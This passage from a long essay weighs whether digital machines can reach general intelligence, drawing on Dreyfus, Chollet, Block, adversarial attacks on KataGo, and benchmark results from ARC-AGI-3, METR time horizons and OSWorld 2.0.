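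Pattern recognition had long seemed to be the crucial missing part. In an article that Dreyfus quoted, Selfridge and Neisser suspected that machines' successes in problem-solving would remain "isolated technical triumphs" without programs that could perceive patterns. Dreyfus agreed that progress in games, problem-solving and translation all depended on pattern recognition. But Selfridge and Neisser had called it only necessary, not sufficient, so the image-recognition programs of the 2010s did not necessarily supply the last missing part.

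The premise about combining abilities is the safest. If one program recognises faces and another plans routes, a third program can run both and pass the results from one to the other. This takes about as long as the two running times added together, plus a little for the handover. Nothing about digital hardware prevents two programs from working together, though deciding when to use each ability may be hard for the programmer.

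The claim that digital machines can already plan is less secure, because "planning" can mean two things. AlphaZero plans within a game whose moves and goal people have supplied, whereas a family moving house has to work out for itself what the options are and what would count as a good result. In Newell and Simon's account, a problem-solver needs a "problem space", which represents the situations that can arise, and a way of generating moves between them. They said that how a program could produce these for itself was "still very much on the frontier" of research. Even MuZero relied on people for its possible actions and its rewards. Digital machines have certainly planned when people supplied the options and the goal, but the argument requires machines that can work these out for themselves.

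The argument depends on the premise that nothing else is required, which is also the hardest premise to support. Newell and Simon tried to find out what human problem-solving involves by asking people to think aloud while they worked on logic problems. They compared the transcripts, step by step, with the output of their program GPS, the General Problem Solver. At one point a subject went back and corrected an earlier step, while GPS carried on. Newell and Simon admitted that this "clearly implies a mechanism" that GPS lacked, and suggested giving the program a little hindsight about its past actions.

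Dreyfus compared this suggestion to the epicycles that ancient astronomers added to save their theory of the planets. He thought the subject was doing something other than searching. Programs that go back and undo their own steps are now routine, so digital hardware can implement at least part of the missing mechanism. But a small logic puzzle was enough to expose a gap in the list of components, and a wider range of tasks might expose many more.

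Hassabis thinks today's list is incomplete too. In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, he says AI systems still lack "true creativity", by which he means the ability to come up with a worthwhile conjecture as well as to prove one. He also says the systems are inconsistent, since a model that solves Olympiad problems can still make mistakes in elementary mathematics when someone words the question differently. One test he proposes is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

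None of this makes Hassabis doubt digital hardware. He expects today's large models to form the backbone of a general system, though a few more breakthroughs in method may be necessary. He may be right, but he is predicting that digital machines will acquire the missing abilities, not arguing that they already have them all. The human brain shows that a physical system can have every component of general intelligence, but it does not show that a digital system can.

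### Why a success counts for more than a failure

A computer's hardware is good enough for a task if at least one program would make the computer do it, so one working program is enough to prove it. No list of failed programs can prove that the hardware is inadequate, because that would mean every possible program fails. There are about 10^301 possible programs just 1,000 bits long, which is shorter than a text message, and researchers have tried hardly any of them.

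Newell and Simon treated a failed program as a reason to try a different one. They wrote that inspecting the program after a few runs "reveals the flaw and lets us proceed to the next attempt". In 1965, Dreyfus instead concluded from the failures he had collected that "the boundary is near".

One of Dreyfus's examples was a machine for reading print. In 1957 a researcher predicted that a device that could read a whole page at a glance was about two years away. In 1959 the best estimates were five years. In 1963 Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary for translation, expected such machines to handle only very uniform print, such as ordinary typewriting, for the foreseeable future. Dreyfus remarked that the horizon seemed to be receding at an accelerating rate. Today an ordinary phone can read a page from a photograph. The phone is still a digital machine, but it has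 a better program and far more speed and memory than anyone had in 1963.

Optimists of the time also sometimes claimed too much. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early collection of AI papers, wrote that nothing suggested machines would always fall short of people. Dreyfus replied by imagining a fifteenth-century alchemist making the same claim about turning base metals into gold. His objection was fair, because the lack of proof that a barrier exists is little reason to think there isn't one.

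Yet the comparison with alchemy also works against Dreyfus. As he pointed out, people did eventually turn lead into gold, once they had learned to work on the nucleus of the atom. The alchemists failed for centuries because they were using the wrong methods, not because of the lead.

If many research groups tried very different programs on powerful machines for decades and all failed at the same task, a hardware barrier would become more likely. But the evidence would build up slowly, because the groups might have missed a good idea.

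### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how much a success should change someone's mind. The probability of a hypothesis H after seeing some evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H), usually called the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the overall chance of seeing the evidence, the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over all the hypotheses.

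Suppose that in 2010 someone assigns a probability of 0.2 to a hardware barrier that covers games and perception, 0.2 to a hardware barrier that covers only open-ended tasks, and 0.6 to no hardware barrier. Then a digital machine reaches superhuman strength at Go.

If a barrier covered games, this success would be very surprising, so she puts its chance at 0.05. She does not make it zero because the barrier might be weaker than its supporters thought. Under either of the other hypotheses, she puts the chance at 0.8 rather than 1, since researchers might have failed to find a good method even with no barrier in their way. All these numbers are invented.

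| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of superhuman Go | Prior × chance | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier covers games and perception | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| Barrier covers only open-ended tasks | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.246 |
| No barrier | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.738 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.65, and dividing each entry by 0.65 gives the last column. The probability of a barrier covering games and perception falls from 0.2 to about 0.015. The probability of no barrier rises from 0.6 to about 0.74, so the success at Go is some evidence for the optimists. But all of that gain comes from the lower probability of a barrier covering games. No barrier is still three times as likely as a barrier to open-ended tasks, as it was before the match. Superhuman chess and shogi would not change this ratio either, if she thought that each was equally likely under both hypotheses.

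The ratio does change if she thinks that Go draws on some of the same abilities as open-ended tasks, because a barrier to open-ended tasks would then make success at Go less likely too. Suppose she lowers the chance of success at Go under such a barrier from 0.8 to 0.4 and changes nothing else. The three probabilities become about 0.018, 0.140 and 0.842, so having no barrier is now six times as likely as having a barrier to open-ended tasks. Much of the disagreement about what AlphaGo proved is disagreement about this chance, which people set lower the more they think that Go and everyday life call on the same abilities.

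The same method shows that success can change the odds much more than failure. Suppose the odds are again 1 to 3 between a barrier to open-ended tasks and no barrier, and researchers spend ten years trying to build a machine that can run a village school. Their chance of success is 0.02 if there is a barrier and 0.3 if there is not. If they succeed, the odds fall to 1 to 45, and the barrier looks very unlikely. If they fail, the odds rise only to about 1 to 2, because they would probably have failed even without a barrier.

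## Why success on bounded tasks may not extend to general intelligence

A program that beats everyone at Go would be no use in a village school. Critics of the argument from past successes have given several reasons, most of them good, why skill at bounded tasks may be poor evidence of general intelligence. But even if success at Go is poor evidence that a digital machine could run a school, it does not follow that no digital machine ever could.

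### The first-step fallacy

Oettinger's mechanical dictionary of 1954 could replace the words of a text, one by one, with words in another language. Many researchers took this as the start of automatic translation and expected a working system soon. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who reviewed their progress, thought that easy early successes had misled them. In a passage that Dreyfus quoted in 1965, he wrote that the problems they had solved were "indeed many but just the simplest ones", while the few that remained were very hard. By then, five government agencies had spent about $16 million on the work.

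Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for this kind of reasoning, and Dreyfus used it against AI research as a whole. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's later definition of the fallacy as the claim that "we have been inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI". On that view, any improvement in a program counts as progress, however trivial. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

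Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. The first is assuming that success on narrow tasks is progress toward general intelligence. She describes a long history of false starts. In 1958 the US Navy expected its perceptron, a simple ancestor of today's neural networks, to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. By 1973, gloomy official reports in Britain and the United States had led funders to cut their support sharply. Hopes rose again in the 1980s with expert systems, which applied rules written down by specialists. They fell when these programs coped badly with anything new.

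This history is a good reason to distrust forecasts. *AI prediction case study 2* concludes that the computer scientists of 1965 should at least have accepted that Dreyfus might be partly right, and watched to see whether the cycle continued. But a missed forecast doesn't show that a machine is impossible. Several car makers promised self-driving cars by 2020, and Mitchell counts this among the failed predictions, though driverless taxis now carry passengers in some cities.

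The comparison with a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon is convincing because everyone knows that trees are far too short. No such limit is known for programs on digital computers, so a critic has to say what the obstacle is.

In 1960, Bar-Hillel claimed that no program anyone could imagine would let a computer work out what "pen" means in "The box was in the pen," in a story about a boy who finds his toy box. A reader knows that it means a playpen, because a toy box would not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that a computer would need an endless supply of such facts about the world. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and run on digital chips, now usually interpret the sentence correctly. It is famous enough that it was probably in their training data, but they also handle new sentences of the same kind. Bar-Hillel's obstacle was real and held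 up translation for decades, but it came from the methods of the time rather than from digital hardware.

The first-step fallacy is a fair charge against anyone who thinks that superhuman play at Go must have brought general intelligence closer. It is much weaker against someone who claims only that the hardware is good enough. Even if no amount of improvement would turn a Go program into a general system, a quite different program on the same chips might be one.

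### Fixed rules, a clear score and a perfect simulator

Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of practice games against itself. These are as good as real games because the simulation follows exactly the same rules.

Teaching is a less bounded task than a formal game. No rule book lists everything a new teacher might do about a child who refuses to read, people disagree about what would count as success, and a simulated class is not much like a real one. In 1965 Dreyfus contrasted formal games, whose meanings are explicit and independent of context, with "our everyday activities in indeterminate situations". He thought that in everyday life a person has to work out what is relevant before starting on the problem.

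The second fallacy Mitchell describes is the assumption that tasks are as easy or hard for machines as they are for people. DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains". The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades is much more challenging for AI, since players must act, use language and guess what others are thinking. Mitchell attributes the fallacy to people being largely unaware of how complicated their own thinking is. Charades was far beyond any AI system when she wrote in 2021, but this describes only the programs of the time.

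#### The frame problem

The frame problem is the best-known attempt to say exactly what makes everyday situations hard for a program. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969, when researchers hoped to control robots with logic. Suppose a robot's program contains the statements "the cup is on the table" and "the door is shut", and a rule that picking up the cup leaves the robot holding it. Anyone can see that the door is still shut after the robot picks up the cup, but this does not follow from the statements and the rule.

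The programmer could add a rule saying that picking up the cup does not open the door. But with 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, there are 100,000 pairs of an action and a fact, and nearly all of them would need a rule like this. Logicians eventually found a much shorter way. For each fact F and any action *a*, they write

F is true after *a* if and only if *a* makes F true, or F was true before and *a* does not make F false.

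This takes 1,000 rules instead of nearly 100,000, and it works well as long as the programmer knows what each action can change.

Philosophers took up a wider version of the problem: how to tell what an action might change. Carrying a cup of tea across a room moves the tea, cools it a little and may spill some on the carpet, but it does not affect the price of tea. In 1984 Daniel Dennett illustrated the difficulty with a story about robots. The first robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions, but the bomb goes off when it has only just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, fails to act because it is busy identifying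 thousands of them to ignore.

The rules of Go specify everything that a move changes, so a machine playing Go doesn't have to work this out for itself. Success at Go is therefore little evidence that a machine could handle a situation where nobody has specified what matters.

Dreyfus argued that digital hardware causes a related difficulty. In his view, a digital computer can deal only with discrete, unambiguous information, so it has to treat parts of a situation in isolation where a person would take in the context. But a machine with unambiguous parts can still represent something ambiguous. A printed novel consists of discrete letters, yet critics can disagree about what it means. Likewise, a program can store a 70% probability that "pen" means a playpen and revise it based on the next sentence.

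The frame problem is a limit of programs that reason from explicit lists of facts. A neural network does not check each fact for relevance, because its trained weights already give some features of a situation more influence than others. Whether this works reliably enough for everyday life has to be tested by experiment. People also sometimes overlook relevant facts.

The lack of a simulator is harder to overcome. A robot that learns to wash dishes by trial and error will break a lot of them, and it cannot practise a million times overnight. But any learner faces this difficulty, whatever it is made of. Children also learn about the world without a rule book or an official score, so the task is possible. Nobody has shown that a digital machine could not learn in a similar way.

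### Skill without general ability

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains why playing chess very well suggests intelligence in a person but not in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a human champion must have used a general ability to learn, which would have worked for many other skills too. A program's developers can instead build in their own knowledge of the game or train the program on large amounts of data. With unlimited amounts of either, Chollet argues, they can produce as much skill as they like, and the program's score will not show how well it would cope with anything new.

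AlphaZero trained on about 2.9 billion chess positions over 700,000 steps. Someone who played ten games a day for twenty years would see roughly six million, assuming 80 positions per game. AlphaZero trained on almost 500 times as many, yet its chess network could play only chess.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. He distinguishes four degrees of generalisation:

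- **None.** A noughts-and-crosses program that has worked through every possible position never meets anything new.
- **Local.** An image program that has trained on photographs of cats and dogs can sort new photographs of cats and dogs.
- **Broad.** A robot could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee, coping with things its designers had not foreseen.
- **Extreme.** A system can handle entirely new kinds of task, which share only abstract features with anything it has met before.

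In 2019 Chollet doubted that even the most advanced AI systems had reached broad generalisation. He thought that only people, and possibly some other animals, had reached the higher degree he called extreme generalisation.

Chollet asks whether a task is new to the developers as well as to the system. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Each puzzle might be new to the program, but Evans had already worked out how to solve puzzles of that kind and written his solution into the code. Chollet says that in cases like this the developers are the ones solving the test.

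This gives sceptics a reply to the complaint, made by Aaronson and before him by the historian Pamela McCorduck, that they keep changing the task. Chollet thinks the complaint confuses the intelligence of the people who write a chess program with that of the program itself. In his view, the only task that can demonstrate a system's intelligence is learning a wide range of new skills.

People also have a head start, because much of what a baby can do comes from a long period of evolution. Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that the parts of the brain that handle perception and movement encode "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". Chollet accepts that people have innate knowledge, and says a fair comparison should give machines and people similar starting points. He designed a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with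 this in mind.

Other critics doubt the definition itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC puzzles may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether all of intelligence comes down to learning skills efficiently, but says it is hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet's objection depends only on this weaker claim. If efficient learning is even part of general intelligence, a Go score leaves out something important, because it does not show how much practice the program needed.

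None of this is evidence against digital hardware. How much a system learns from an example depends heavily on its learning method, and Chollet offered his definition to help AI researchers find better methods. He gives no reason why a machine with discrete states would have to learn inefficiently. Programs running on digital chips did badly on the ARC puzzles at first but have since improved greatly.

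### Shortcuts

If nearly all the cows in a set of training photographs are in fields and nearly all the camels are on sand, a network can learn to tell the animals apart from the ground beneath them. It will do just as well on new photographs from the same collection, but it may label a cow on a beach as a camel.

In shortcut learning, a program finds a pattern that gives the right answers on its training examples but fails elsewhere. Robert Geirhos and colleagues examined it across several fields of deep learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Summarising this and related work, *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) notes that networks may use the background or texture of an image instead of the object, and may label the same object differently in different surroundings. People can also plant shortcuts deliberately by adding carefully chosen noise to training images, and a network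 trained on those images then performs very poorly on ordinary ones.

Shortcuts weaken the argument from past successes because a test can have the same regularities as the training data. Nobody can tell from an ImageNet error rate alone how often a program got the right answer by recognising the object and how often it did so by using the background.

Mitchell's third fallacy, "wishful mnemonics", makes the limits of success on bounded tasks easier to overlook. The term comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling such a part "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood anything. Mitchell says the names of tests can mislead people in the same way. When programs beat the measured human score on tests with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset",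 the results led to a headline that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The programs had beaten people at a limited test, which a machine could often pass by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

Animals also find shortcuts, so they are not specific to digital hardware. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching the questioner, who relaxed slightly when the horse reached the right number. Hans could use this shortcut because the test let him see the questioner.

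#### The attacks on KataGo

One striking failure of this kind is in Go. KataGo, an open-source program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang and colleagues, reports the results of training another program specifically to beat it.

The attacking program wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, not by playing good Go. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. In the "cyclic attack", the program lures KataGo into forming a large loop of connected stones, then gradually surrounds the loop. KataGo plays as if the loop were safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board. The attack can work even when KataGo's search makes ten million visits to possible positions before each move. One of Wang's co-authors,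 an expert Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and won convincingly against a range of superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the problem by adding positions from such games to the program's training data, and in February 2024 they added positions from two more attacking programs. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers then trained one of their older attackers further and got a new version of the cyclic attack, with a larger and more oblong loop. It won 56% of its games against the updated KataGo, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

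The repairs helped somewhat. The new attack won less often than the original had against an unprotected KataGo, and its success rate fell as KataGo searched more. The extra training probably made attacks harder to find, but it did not remove the weakness, even though it included many examples of the trick. A person who had lost to the trick a few times would probably learn to watch for loops of any shape.

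AlphaGo still beat Lee Sedol, so the claim that no digital machine could do that is false despite the cyclic attack. But the attack does weaken the argument that superhuman Go is a sign of abilities that would also be useful elsewhere. KataGo played millions of games without learning to recognize reliably when a group of stones is in danger, which beginners learn in their first week.

Digital hardware does not cause this weakness. A few lines of ordinary code can count the empty points next to a loop of stones, and the program that discovered the attack also ran on digital chips. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that researchers did not fully understand why neural networks are so brittle. They disagreed about whether more data and more layers would be enough or whether something more fundamental was missing. The missing element, if there is one, may belong in the program rather than the hardware.

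### The giant lookup table

Because success on a single task may not demonstrate general intelligence, AI researchers have built tests out of dozens of video games or a wide range of language exercises. Chollet objects that developers know the tasks in advance, so they can prepare a program for each one, however long the list is.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block took this idea to its limit by considering every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The number of these conversations is finite because a keyboard has finitely many keys and people can type only so fast. Block imagined a huge team of programmers going through them all and keeping those in which one side's replies always make sense.

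A very simple machine could hold a conversation by looking up stored ones. When the questioner types a sentence A, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. When the questioner answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and repeats the process. It would do well at Turing's imitation game for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, that is because one of the programmers thought of it.

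Block compares the machine to a man who looks like a genius because he plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build a machine that stores every possible hour-long conversation. Block considers an estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of them make sense, and an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. If each atom could store one conversation, there would be room for all five-sentence conversations (10^75) but not all six-sentence conversations (10^90).

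Block responds that his machine need only be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute one. He adds that a smaller vocabulary and clever tricks might make a more modest version feasible.

*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that the program's table must be exhaustive and that nobody may fill it in by having conscious beings act out replies to every possible input. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber goes further in *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015), defending the Turing test by arguing that no memorising machine could pass it.

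Block's machine, surprisingly, supports optimism about what digital hardware can do. He extends the argument from conversation to everything a person does. An intelligent being could have eyes that work like a film camera, sending the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures is finite, and so is the number of series the being could see in a lifetime. Programmers could in principle list every series in a table, with a sensible response to each. Block concludes that a robot with such a table could have "every behavioral capacity possessed by humans".

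A lookup table is clearly digital. If Block is right, a digital machine with unlimited memory could match everything a person does in a lifetime, so no computability limit prevents it. The table is infeasible because it needs too much memory, but that limit applies to one extremely wasteful method. A brain couldn't store 10^1500 conversations either, so people must work out most of their replies as they go, and a digital machine would have to do the same.

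The size of the table also helps explain how a short test can be evidence of an open-ended ability. A driving examiner watches a learner for about forty minutes and concludes that she can handle roads neither of them has seen. This is reasonable because nobody could memorise what to do at every junction in the country. Chollet wants tests of AI to work the same way, with tasks that are new to both the program and its developers. It is hard to be sure the tasks are new, especially for a program trained on a large part of the internet.

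Mitchell's fourth fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites research on embodied cognition, which suggests that even abstract thinking depends on the brain systems for perception and movement. In her view, human intelligence is a tightly integrated whole that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and it is not clear that anyone could separate them. If she is right, engineers may not be able to create general intelligence by building perception, pattern recognition and planning separately and then combining them.

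That would weaken the argument from shared components, but it would not rule out digital hardware. A robot can have a body and a digital processor, and its designers can train all the parts of its program together. Mitchell recommends learning from how young children develop common sense. Turing similarly suggested in 1950 writing a program to simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's.

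## What systems that handle many kinds of task add to the evidence

AlphaZero's chess network could not play Go, and AlexNet could only label photographs. The leading AI systems of 2026 are much broader. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, each use one set of weights to translate letters, write programs, interpret pictures and solve mathematics problems. These models run on digital chips, many descended from the graphics cards that AlexNet used.

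### Why one broad system counts for more than many narrow ones

If a laboratory builds thirty programs for thirty tasks, each one shows that digital hardware can support another skill, but people did much of the work that required general intelligence. They noticed each new problem, collected the examples and decided what would count as success, and they would have to do this again for a thirty-first task. If a single model does all thirty tasks and then a thirty-first that nobody prepared it for, the machine itself has some ability to handle new tasks.

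Unlike superhuman Go, such a success would also be good evidence against a barrier that affects only open-ended tasks. But it is hard to be sure that a task is new to a model trained on much of the internet.

A fair test therefore needs tasks that are new to the model and its developers, and the testers must keep them private so that nobody can train on them. People without special preparation should take the same test to provide a human level for comparison. The testers should also limit or count practice, because solving a puzzle on the second attempt takes more intelligence than solving it on the ten-thousandth.

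### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI (for artificial general intelligence), with most of these conditions in mind. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most AI approaches scored below 20% on the original set until 2024. Scores then rose quickly, and a harder set followed in 2025.

Some of that rise probably came from training on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, explains how a developer could have a model invent millions of such puzzles, check its own solutions and train on them. The foundation found a sign of such training when it tested Google's Gemini 3. It gave the model grids of numbers without explaining that the numbers stood for colours, yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching the colour code ARC uses. The test puzzles were private, but the model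 had evidently been trained on others like them.

The third set, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to discover everything else, including the goal, by trying things. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can block one another.

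The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They kept 110 of the 135 games private and designed them to be unlike the public ones.

Ten members of the public tried each game once. The foundation correctly says that humans can solve 100% of the games, in the sense that at least two of the ten people finished each one. The designers left out games that did not meet this standard. An ordinary person would not necessarily finish them all.

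A machine's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *h* is the number of actions that a typical successful person took, and *a* is the number the machine took. If a person needs 10 actions, a machine that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A machine that takes fewer actions than the person earns a small bonus, but the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the last counts five times as much as the first.

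When the test was released in March, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. A model could get about that score by matching people on the first level of four of the test's 55 games and scoring nothing on the rest. In July, the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for OpenAI's new model.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* concluded in March that even systems good at the earlier puzzles "lack the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence". That was a reasonable description of the models available then, but it soon became outdated.

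Even the early failures gave little evidence about hardware. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an untrained program for a preview version of the games. The program mapped the situations it reached and explored them systematically. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, far more than agents built on leading language models. (An agent is a model that acts in repeated steps towards a goal.) Digital machines could therefore already solve many of these levels, though not by the method that was getting the most attention. The result also exposed a weakness in the preview, since systematic searching is not much like understanding. The final scoring penalises wasted actions, which leaves less room for this approach.

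### The same model with different software around it

A language model plays these games through a harness, a program that passes it each new picture, sends its action to the game and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory tools to preserve the model's reasoning between turns, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and to condense long conversations.

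The difference was very large. The table gives Astra's scores at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The best run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

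Other models' scores also depend on how the models are run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game when it was allowed to keep its reasoning and condense its history. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. In the public game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University.

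Astra scored 62.7%. With better memory management, the same model gained nearly all of the remaining 37 points on the same kind of hardware. A low score doesn't establish a limit on digital hardware, because it reflects only how one combination of model and software performed.

A harness can also hide human help. On a different game, BP35, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with or without the Duke harness. If people have to write new software for every game, they are still supplying the generality. The combined system would be a success for digital hardware, since the harness is also a program, but it would not be general. This objection applies less to the adapter because OpenAI did not tailor it to particular games. Still, ARC Prize believes that a future general system should manage with the Standard harness, and uses that harness to compare companies. TNW complains that a widely repeated comparison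 set Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. It also invented a shorthand for its notes, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which recorded the turn, the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. In a comment that OpenAI published, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

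ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and an action always has the same effect in the same situation. Developers also had six months to practise on similar games before Astra's test, though the unusual private games should have made that practice less useful.

### How long a task can a machine finish?

Most of the games take people only a few minutes. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures performance on longer work by time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that an agent would complete in half its attempts, where length is the time a human expert needs.

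Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. A curve of this kind has the form

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and β says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If β were 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon would finish 80% of half-hour tasks but only 20% of eight-hour tasks.

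In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR estimated that o3, an OpenAI model, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning it could complete about half of the tasks that take human experts that long. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. By May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

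The "or more" is needed because METR had nearly run out of tasks long enough to test the best models and called any figure above 16 hours unreliable. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks and the statistics. METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January but could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models. The new values mostly fell within the old margins of error. In March, it corrected its calculations, which cut some recent values by up to 20%.

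A more basic limitation is that the tasks all involve software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends in other areas, including self-driving cars, but had to use less reliable data. A 16-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model could take over any two-day job. Even on METR's own tasks of that length, it would fail half the time.

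### Office work

The results are less impressive when agents have to use a computer as an office worker does. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that reported scores for several models are above the human level on OSWorld-Verified, an older test of short computer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, introduced 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the older test.

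In one of them, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through emails and bank records, and look up an employee's details in an old report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim requires. The agent also encounters an inconsistency that it can resolve only by asking the user.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best performer in the original tests, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full, compared with 83.5% on the older test. It scored 54.8% when partial work counted. Epoch AI explains that full completion is a harsh standard because an agent must pass every checkpoint in a task. The tasks average about 27 checkpoints, so an agent with an independent 97% chance of passing each one would complete only about 44% of the tasks (0.97^27 ≈ 0.44).

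The agents could click, type and write code well enough. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. Some people work the same way, so these failures are not good evidence of a limit specific to digital hardware.

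Later figures are higher. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 fully completed 39.6% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7%, according to Vellum, a software company. But Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard, warns that the Fable run used modified tasks and grading, so its result can't be compared directly with the original 20.6%. Astra's reported 72.6% is a partial score on a subset of the tasks, so it doesn't mean that Astra completed nearly three quarters of them.

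### Research without an answer key

The strongest recent evidence against the optimists comes from tests of AI agents on scientific research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further money for experiments. It then had to submit a paper, which one of the original study's authors reviewed.

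This is close to a fair test of open-ended work because the agents could not look up the findings and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

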